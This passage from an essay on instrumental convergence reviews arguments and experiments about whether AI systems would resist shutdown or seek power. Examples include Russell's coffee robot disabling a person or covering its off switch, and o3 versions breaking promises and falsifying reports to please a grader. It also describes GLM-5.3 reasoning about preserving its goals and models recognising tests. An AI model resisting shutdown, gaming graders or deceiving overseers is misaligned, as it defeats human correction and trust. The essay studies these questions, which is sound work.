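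Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general idea instrumental convergence and listed five things that would help with almost any final goal: survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people fill in their tax returns because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, not because they feel an urge to. An AI might similarly avoid shutdown because being shut down would keep it from achieving its goals.

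Bostrom also attached several conditions. The goal has to extend into the future. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any single copy. Pursuing any of the five things has drawbacks, which sometimes outweigh the benefits. For example, a young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. An agent with equally powerful rivals may also gain little by trying to seize resources. Bostrom's prediction of unlimited expansion is mainly about a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can acquire more resources with very little effort.

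On this account, Cegłowski's roommate was behaving sensibly. He needed a sofa, a computer and an internet connection, and ruling the world would have done little to improve the game he was playing. But he presumably wanted the electricity to stay on, and he would have objected if someone had tried to take the computer. Orangutans likewise have little to gain from ruling one another, because the fruit they eat is thinly scattered through the forest. These examples are good evidence that intelligent beings often don't seek power when it would do little for them, but weaker evidence about an AI with a goal that more power would always serve.

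### Russell's coffee robot

In September 2019 LeCun posted the *Scientific American* article on Facebook, and several well-known AI researchers argued about it in the comments. Stuart Russell gave a simple counterexample, a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said that however small the chance of being switched off, the robot's best plan necessarily includes pressing the button, even though it has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

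Some numbers make it easier to see what the argument depends on. Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the probability that the person switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee. If p is 0.01 and the robot leaves the person alone, its expected score is 1 − p, or 0.99. Disabling the person removes that risk but can have three kinds of cost:

- c is the effort it takes.
- q is the probability that the attempt goes wrong and the robot never delivers the coffee, for example because other people retaliate.
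- w is a penalty that the designers have put in the objective for harming people.

The expected score is then 1 − q − c − w. This beats 1 − p only if

p > c + q + w.

| Case | c | q | w | Total | Disables the person when p = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Small practical costs | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Retaliation is likely | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.201 | No |
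| Penalty for harming people | 0.001 | 0.002 | 10 | 10.003 | No |

In Russell's version, pressing the button always works and has no downside, so the robot would press it even if the chance of shutdown were one in a billion.

Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the best solution. He argued that killing people is risky unless the robot is omnipotent, because others will retaliate or build "protector robots" to stop it. In terms of the inequality, he argued that q is large. LeCun argued that designers would make w large. He said only unbelievably stupid people would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and later compared this to building a car without brakes. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that it would be odd to build a coffee robot able to kill people without also teaching it that coffee is not worth a life.

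Russell replied that he had only described the optimal behavior in the problem he had defined. He was right, and his example refutes the claim that a machine needs a survival instinct to resist shutdown. But it doesn't show that resisting will be as easy for real robots as it is in the example.

A sufficient penalty is easy to choose in this example. Since p can't be greater than 1, any w above 1 stops the robot from disabling the person. However, the penalty has to keep up with the value of the task. If the task is worth V instead of 1, the robot disables the person when

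(p − q) × V > c + w.

If V is a million, p is 0.01 and q is close to zero, the robot gains about 10,000 by disabling the person, so a penalty of 1 makes almost no difference.

Designers also have to think of every way the robot could protect itself. Zador pointed out that an omnipotent robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that this was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Each method of resisting has its own values of c, q and w, and the robot will choose the one with the lowest total. Suppose the designers set a penalty of 10 for harming people but none for covering the switch, which takes 0.001 in effort and has a failure risk of 0.002. The total for covering the switch is 0.003, so the robot does that. If the designers then add a penalty for covering the switch, the robot might lock the kitchen door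 or tell the person that the switch is broken.

Russell wanted to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore avoid interfering with things people might care about. He saw no hope of working out the right values in advance and putting them into the machine. An uncertain robot might think there is a 5% chance that people would mind a covered switch as much as an injury, which has a penalty of 10. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, far more than the 0.01 it could gain, so it leaves the switch alone even though nobody listed covering the switch as something to avoid. If the robot were wrongly certain that nobody minded, the expected penalty would be zero and it would cover the switch, so the approach depends on the robot having reasonable doubts.

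### LeCun's five reasons

LeCun gave five reasons why the coffee robot didn't worry him. The first was that the robot's interest in surviving disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single errand, but the robot could still resist before the delivery, and a robot that has to bring coffee every morning is never finished. Bostrom had also suggested that even a limited goal might not stay limited. An AI that wants to make 32 paperclips can't be certain that it has made exactly 32, so it may keep checking and acquiring resources to check with. But this example works only if the AI has no penalty for the effort of checking. If success is worth 1 and the AI is already 99.9% sure, another check can gain it at most 0.001, so an effort penalty of 0.002 would make it stop. LeCun's first reason is therefore sound for limited tasks, as long as the designers also include a modest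 penalty for effort.

His second reason was that designers would include safeguard terms, which the penalty w represents. His third was that people could add new terms when an AI behaved badly in ways they hadn't foreseen. This answers the worry about forgotten penalties well, because the first attempt doesn't have to be perfect. LeCun thought correcting machines would be much easier than correcting people, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, while society can influence people only through education and laws. But an AI has the same reason to resist a new objective as to resist shutdown. If someone reprograms the coffee robot to make tea, it will not bring any coffee. The probability p therefore has to include the chance that people will change the robot's objective, and LeCun's method works only if the robot lets them.

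The fourth and fifth reasons both increase q, the risk that resistance fails. LeCun noted that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. This point is more reassuring about one robot in a kitchen than about software with copies in many data centres. He also said that a second machine designed only to stop the first would win every time with similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. That claim looks weaker now that general language models do many jobs that used to need separate programs. Russell remarked that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would approve of LeCun's solution. Yoshua Bengio took this to mean that the guard robots would be armed and could have faulty objectives of their own.

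LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, and again cited orangutans. He is right in the coffee example, because removing the risk of shutdown is worth 0.01 of a cup of coffee to the robot, and almost any built-in concern for people would outweigh that. But an instrumental goal gets all its strength from the goal it serves, so it becomes a strong motive when that goal matters a great deal to the AI and someone is likely to interfere.

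Bengio thought the argument depended on whether people could solve the problem of misaligned objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity. The figure was only Bengio's guess at their attitudes, but people who agree about the odds can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

By the end, LeCun agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective and that people must be able to update objectives when bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that people couldn't change and enough power to threaten humanity. Bengio worried that people would have less time to react as AI became more powerful. A weak agent's mistakes are local, but a powerful agent could do enormous damage before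 anyone corrected it. He also worried that a greedy or careless person might leave out the safeguards.

When LeCun suggested using equally powerful AIs to set the objectives, Bengio answered with an example from image generation. Some systems train one network to make fake pictures and a second to detect them. If the detector stops learning, the network making the pictures may find one that fools it and produce little else. An AI trained against an imperfect judge could likewise learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

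LeCun also thought the discussion was premature, because almost no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. AI agents now plan and carry out software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so this is now a much weaker reason to postpone the question.

### A theorem about power

Critics could fairly say that Russell chose the coffee robot because it suited his argument. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a result that covers most goals.

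A small example illustrates the main idea. An AI has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a single outcome, and the second leads to a room where the AI can choose among three others. We don't know how much the AI values each outcome, so we draw four values at random, independently and from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best of the four. The second door is the better choice three times in four, because it leads to three of the four outcomes.

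Now suppose that the first door is shutdown and the second leads to a thousand outcomes. For 1,000 out of every 1,001 sets of values, the AI does better by avoiding shutdown, even though the calculation doesn't include any desire to survive.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power roughly as the best result it can achieve from its present position, averaged over many possible reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to every state of the world. If the values in the small case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcome behind the first door is worth 1/2 on average, and the best of the three behind the second door is worth 3/4. So the second door gives the AI more power, and it is also usually the better choice.

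The proof doesn't require random values. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the outcomes. The 10 is behind the first door in 6 of them and behind the second in the other 18. The general theorem rests on the same symmetry. If one choice offers a copy of everything the other offers and more, each set of rewards that favours the choice with fewer outcomes can be rearranged into one that favours the choice with more.

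Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single frozen screen, but a surviving player can still reach thousands of positions. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them are very different from the game's real scoring system.

The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally, which even superhuman trained systems rarely do, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent knows which one it is in. The broadest version also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. An AI that cares only about the next moment is equally likely to prefer either door if each opens onto one corridor, whatever lies further on.

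"Most" also means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random, but they add that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to specify. They also did not prove that AI would try to take over. They proved that optimal agents tend to keep their options open, and only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

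Turner has corrected some of the stronger claims. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* describes one early result as "a bit tautological", because both sides of the relationship implicitly depended on the same variable. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which seeking power is usually a mistake. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This can happen because power is an average, so an action that is slightly worse for most reward functions but much better for others can lead to the state with more power.

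### Wanting power and pursuing it

Philosophers have criticized the step from "power would be useful" to "the AI will seek power". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power. The strongest is that many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. According to Thorstad, the argument for catastrophe requires this third claim.

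Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, so he hopes to receive his monthly salary. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue power only in this moderate way, and few would want to rule the world even if they could.

An AI's values could restrain it just as a large w restrains the coffee robot. Thorstad accepts that AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree, but an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned without being dangerous. To show that AI is dangerous, one would have to show that its values will be wrong enough for it to accept humanity's disempowerment.

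Thorstad sees little reason to expect such values in systems that understand human instructions and morality. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal makes a disaster caused by simple misunderstanding seem less likely, but it is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do, since a bank robber can also explain why robbery is wrong. Thorstad acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

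Thorstad's third claim may also be stronger than the argument for danger requires. He takes his version of that argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who says only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people. One sufficiently capable AI with the wrong values could be enough to cause a disaster, especially if people ran many copies of it. But the probability of disaster depends heavily on how often such values arise, and instrumental convergence provides no estimate of how often they do.

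In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes a related distinction between what is valuable to have and what is rational to pursue. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but does not plan to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to build up resources first, because that would delay the milk.

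Gallow objects to the answer that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow's reason is that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about the AI's desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open. The objection is fair against the claim that all drawbacks shrink with intelligence. It is less convincing about time and risk, because an AI that can acquire resources quickly and reliably gives up less of whatever else it wants.

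Gallow then asked what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that it would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, resources or better reasoning. A bias towards having more choices later can favour survival in a particular situation, but it is not a general bias towards survival. The biases he did find are weak. With ten options, a bias towards one means only that the AI is more than 10% likely to choose it, so it may still be unlikely to do so.

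In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in some sense, but that this often doesn't help predict what an AI will do, because there may be no way to rank its options by power without knowing its final goals. For example, if an AI can have either a large sum of money or a government's trust, which one gives it more power depends on what it wants to achieve.

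Absolute power, however, would serve any goal at least as well as any other option, because an agent that had it could bring about whatever outcome it liked. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when an AI has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. So the reply to the evolution objection depends partly on the answer to the control objection. An AI has little reason to resist people if doing so would achieve little, but one that could easily overpower them would need some other reason to leave them alone.

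### From random goals to trained ones

The theorem and the work of Gallow and Tarsney mostly treat an AI's goals as unknown and, in effect, random. But developers train their systems to do particular things, including to accept correction. LeCun and Pinker can reasonably say that the behaviour of a randomly chosen mind is a poor guide to that of a carefully designed one.

But trained goals also differ from random ones in a way that makes resistance more likely. An AI's random desires might be satisfied just as well in a world where it no longer exists. Developers train AI agents to finish tasks, such as fixing a program or booking a trip, and an AI usually has to keep running to finish one. Bostrom's self-preservation argument therefore applies better to trained agents than to Gallow's random agents, at least until the task is done.

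Nobody has proved that training produces systems that reason like the coffee robot. Turner has argued that reward shapes a system's habits during training but need not become what the system aims for. On that view, a model rewarded for fetching coffee might have learned only the usual steps and never considered the off switch. Turner has also extended the theorem to some systems that don't choose optimally, provided the same method of choosing can serve many different goals. Applying that extension to a language model still requires knowing how the model chooses. Tarsney also doubts an argument Omohundro relied on, that any well-trained agent must end up maximising expected utility.

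If an AI plans ahead, has a goal it has not yet reached and knows that people may stop it, then it has some reason to prevent them, even though it never evolved. That reason can be weak, but it is stronger when the goal is open-ended rather than a small task, when resistance takes little effort, and when the AI has no other values that count against resisting, such as obeying people. This answers the objection that only evolved creatures could resist shutdown or seek power, but it doesn't show that most advanced AIs will do either. Researchers can test a particular model by giving it a task, telling it that someone is about to shut it down and watching what it does.

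## What experiments show about goals in current AI systems

In some tests of this kind, models have interfered with attempts to switch them off. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that the models had often received contradictory instructions and may simply have alternated between them.

A model that wavers between instructions is very different from Omohundro's chess robot, which has one goal and protects it. To judge whether a model would resist people for the sake of a goal, researchers first need to know whether it pursues any goal consistently, and whether its developers intended that goal.

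### How training can produce a goal that nobody wrote down

During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's many attempts at a task. The score comes without an explanation, so training strengthens whatever the successful attempts tended to have in common.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a programming problem. In four of them it starts by working out how the grader will test the program, and three of those four pass. Two of the other six pass. The model therefore thought about the grader in 40% of all its attempts, but in three of the five successful ones, or 60%. If training made the model behave like its successful attempts, it would then think about the grader 60% of the time, even though the score depended only on passing.

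Biologists have a formula for this, the Price equation. In its simplest form it is

change in how common a trait is = covariance of the trait with success / average success.

The covariance measures how much the trait and success go together. In the example, 30% of attempts had both, compared with the 20% (0.4 × 0.5) expected if the two were unrelated, so the covariance is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing this by the average success of 0.5 gives 0.2, so the trait becomes 20 percentage points more common.

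*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to AI training. In its simplest experiment, the reward depended only on an action's quality, but some actions also had another trait. The trait spread when it tended to accompany good actions and became rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. Training could not create the trait if no action had it to begin with.

Different goals can also produce the same score in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known video-game agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same score. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still jumped over the obstacles on the way,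 so it had kept its skills but was using them to reach the wrong place.

Researchers therefore cannot identify a model's goal from its score. They have to find or build a situation in which the possible goals lead to different behaviour. The model may also have no goal, if training has instilled only habits.

### Goals that people assign

The simplest case is a goal stated in the model's instructions. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of their ability models use to pursue such a goal. They gave models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height.

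One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block, and from this they calculated how tall a tower it would build if it used its full ability. They then defined

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full ability − random result).

For example, two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model can build one of 17.5 centimetres but builds one of 16.5, its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.6. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

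Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of them did not use their full ability. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them.

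The models still ranked in much the same order across the four main tasks, and in a similar order in a separate test where a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. So there seem to be fairly stable differences in how persistently the models pursue a goal. Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

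A low score is ambiguous because the model may have had other goals. Developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which may be why a model stops measuring early. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how much models pursued the goal in the instructions.

A later study of a single agent, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), also found mixed results. The agent coped well with changes to its surroundings that left the task equally hard, and with tasks that required an intermediate goal. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

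Models have improved a great deal since Everitt's tests in the spring of 2025. Today's agents can finish long software tasks, which they could hardly do without keeping to an assigned goal through many setbacks. But the models in Epoch AI's tests still tended to stop after their first attempt.

### Preferences that nobody assigned

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values that models have without any instruction. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B.

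In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three events produced circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, like those of Omohundro's traveller between three cities. If the answers were as arbitrary as coin flips, a quarter of the sets would. The answers fitted a single ranking better as models became more capable. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the option at the top of their own ranking more than 60% of the time.

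Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Its developers presumably chose neither preference. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

The results most relevant to a takeover are mixed. More capable models were more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. They were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about keeping the same final goals. But a model can dislike a described future without acting to prevent it, and Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that the models resisted any change.

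These rankings can hide how much a model's answers depend on the wording of a question. Models can favour whichever option comes first, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. Suppose a model picks world peace over a parrot 95% of the time when peace comes first, but only 45% when it comes second. The average is 70%, so peace ranks above the parrot, even though the model usually picks the parrot when the parrot comes first. A model that always answered "A" would average 50% on every pair, so it would count as indifferent between all the options.

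Larger models were more consistent across such variations, so the result is not entirely due to averaging. But an agent faces a real decision in one particular wording, and it may not do what its average answer implies. The pep talk and the irrelevant cues in the other two studies also changed what models did. The forced choice is another limitation, because it produces a ranking even when a model would otherwise have answered "no preference".

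A consistent ranking may also reflect knowledge rather than desire. Someone who knows a friend's taste well can rank restaurants for that friend without wanting to eat at any of them. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' rankings became more alike as the models got larger, probably because the models had learned from much the same text. They may have picked up a consistent picture of what is good and bad from that text. That picture would influence their advice but wouldn't necessarily give them goals.

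### Working for the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety lab Apollo Research, found better evidence of an unintended goal. They studied reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves the same as a model that shares the developers' aims. To tell the two kinds of model apart, the researchers had to make models believe that the grader and the developers disagreed.

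Telling a model this in its instructions doesn't work well, because it may suspect a test. The researchers instead trained two copies of each model on roughly 9,000 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The first copy's documents claimed that the grader liked single quotation marks in programs while OpenAI's leadership liked double ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how an AI responded to the preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

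Both copies then wrote programs. If the first used single quotes in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the difference of 70 percentage points would show that the model followed the grader. If the model followed the leadership instead, the second copy would use single quotes more often and the difference would be negative.

The researchers needed two opposed parties because an earlier version of the method with only one had failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and given it documents claiming that EU law required a certain programming style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law. With two opposed parties, the method mostly identified whom a model had learned to please. It worked less well for a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

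Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their choices changed much less when users, leadership and the law conflicted with one another, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

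Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
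| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version mostly kept its promise when it believed that honesty earned a higher score, and mostly broke the promise when it believed that dishonesty did. The researchers found a similar pattern when a model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

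This looks much more like a goal than a ranking of parrots and world peace does, because the late version changed its actions in different tasks when it learned more about what would earn approval. Nobody had asked it to put the grader first. The experiment does not show whether the model sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

It is less clear how common this is. The trend comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and the public never used these versions of o3. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was one person's project for a training course. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative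 result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one measure of programming style, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for the first model but only from 2 to 15 for the second. So similar training can affect models very differently.

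### Why varied training might encourage it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, tries to replace guesses about such differences with measurements. It presents a mathematical framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on real training runs. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

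As a made-up example, suppose developers can run 100,000 training attempts. If they use them all on one task, a trick that works only on that task can be reinforced up to 100,000 times. If they spread the attempts evenly over 1,000 tasks, each such trick can be reinforced at most 100 times. Working out what the grader rewards could help on every task, so it can still be reinforced up to 100,000 times.

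The blog post *Physics of RL* makes the same prediction with a much simpler model. In that model, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first. This is a problem for developers, because varied training is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson. Moving the coin around would teach the game agent to look for the coin, but no variety of tasks will penalise a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what each grader wants. Better graders would help, because pleasing the grader would then differ less from doing what people want.

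*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that in ordinary tests, GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might change later models. For example, it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the tasks did not mention training.

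GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. The evidence consists of occasional passages that two people found while reading transcripts, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produces its actions. The passages show that a current model can think of protecting its goals without being prompted to, but they don't show that it has a lasting aim.

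### Whether failures have a direction

If models pursued the wrong goals, they should go wrong in consistent ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Imagine two bathroom scales. One always reads 2 kilograms too high. The other reads 2 kilograms too high half the time and 2 kilograms too low the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4. The first scale's error is all bias, or consistent error, while the second's is all variance, or inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues define "incoherence" as variance's share of total error, so the first scale has an incoherence of 0 and the second has 1. A model that skilfully pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first scale.

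The researchers put each question to a model at least 30 times. The questions came from science and general-knowledge exams, software repair tasks and tests of attitudes related to safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency between attempts. This was not just because hard questions take longer, since the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

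Greater ability had mixed effects on consistency. Within one family of models, larger ones were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In an artificial task, models learned to move step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models learned the right destination faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

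Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results are good evidence against treating current models as the flawless optimisers of Turner's theorem. They are weaker evidence that models become less consistent as they improve, because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount. Suppose a small model has a total error of 10, with 5 from bias and 5 from variance, and a large model has a total error of 2, with 0.4 from bias and 1.6 from variance. Incoherence is 50% in the small model and 80% in the large one, although the large model makes less of both kinds of error.

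The choice of tasks also matters. An exam question has a right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that what training rewarded in their tasks was close to what people intended. They worry that where the two differ, consistent error would come to dominate as models become more capable. The two did differ in the promise-breaking test, and a late version of o3 failed quite consistently there, breaking its promises 87% of the time.

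Averaging several attempts also reduced inconsistency, and the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. This works for exam answers, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

### Characters learned from text

Another account attributes any goals behind goal-like behaviour to the character a language model is playing, not to the model itself. The model first learns to predict text by people with many different aims, so it can continue a saint's letter or a villain's speech. Later training makes it play a helpful assistant most of the time, but a different prompt can produce a different character.

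Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly and even improvise new scenes. The audience learns little from the performance about what the actor wants or will do after the play. Likewise, a model that behaves badly in an elaborate fictional company might behave quite differently in a real one.

The comparison with an actor is reassuring only up to a point, because an AI agent playing a dishonest banker makes real payments if it has access to a real account. Safety depends on which characters a model plays and what brings them out, and developers may not fully control either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that, after later training, models tend to slip back towards tendencies they first learned from text. A model trained on many stories about rebellious machines has learned how such a machine would act, and the paper argues that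 writing about AI can make bad behaviour "self-fulfilling".

The account fits Mazeika's rankings well, since an assistant character would have opinions. It fits the results on o3 less well. The early and late versions were trained on the same text before reinforcement learning, so that text alone cannot explain why the late version gave so much more weight to its grader. One could say that training had taught it to play a character who wants good marks, but its behaviour would still be directed at getting them.

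### A warning from research on apes

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, think researchers are too ready to see human motives in AI. They compare this with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Koko, a gorilla, learned more than 1,000. Their trainers were devoted to them, wrote down the most impressive moments and rarely checked how often such combinations would occur by chance.

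The psychologist Herb Terrace began with the same hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He recorded Nim's conversations with his trainers and counted what Nim signed, but the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. He had apparently learned that signing a lot was a good way to get food.

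Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of whether AI schemes, meaning it secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. Many rely on anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out machines. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Other studies lack a proper comparison. One counted unexpected chess moves as possible attempts to cheat, though they may have just been bad moves.

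They also criticise researchers who give a model few options except blackmail or sabotage and then treat its choice as a sign of what it would do elsewhere. They propose testing ordinary explanations directly, for example by replacing a menacing conflict of goals with a choice between two desserts. They want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

These criticisms apply much more to some of the evidence for goals than to the rest. The report on GLM-5.3 is a collection of anecdotes, though nobody steered the model towards the behaviour they describe. Mazeika and colleagues base large claims about "values" on multiple-choice answers. The work on o3, published a year after the criticism, comes closer to what Terrace did with Nim. It compares copies of the same model that differ in what they have read, counts how often each shows a certain behaviour, and tests the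 method on models whose aims the researchers already know.

### What is left of the goal objection

Current AI agents have goals, at least in the behavioural sense. An agent that spends hours repairing a program, and tries another approach whenever a test fails, is pursuing the goal of a working program. At least one model, the late version of o3, also had a goal that people had not given it. It put its grader's approval ahead of the stated wishes of the company training it.

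A narrower version of the objection still holds. None of these experiments found a model pursuing a goal of its own across unrelated tasks for weeks. Approval comes closest, because a model can seek it in any task. But a model that wants a high score on today's program has a small goal that is soon complete, which gives it little reason to seek power. The danger would be greater if a model cared about its scores in all future tasks, or about controlling whoever awards them. Højmark and colleagues raise the second possibility but did not test for it.

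The results are a poor guide to much more capable systems, partly because the trends conflict. o3 sided with the grader more often as its training went on, while other models' errors became less consistent the longer they worked. Nobody knows which tendency will matter more in a system that works for months, and developers may change how they train models before anyone builds such a system.

The tests may also become less reliable. Some models have already recognised a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and answered accordingly. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents for this reason, but they are unsure whether that method will work on future models, which might realise that someone has planted a belief in them. A good result from such a model would be weaker evidence than the same result from a model today.

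## How harm can come without malice

A machine with the means to do harm and a goal to pursue would still be harmless if nothing it did on the way to its goal hurt anyone. People who raise the malice objection expect machines to be like this, because they assume that harm on a large scale takes ill will. The anthill analogy is a counterexample. It rests on three premises:

1. An effective agent changes the world to suit its goal.
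2. Some of these changes destroy things that other beings need.
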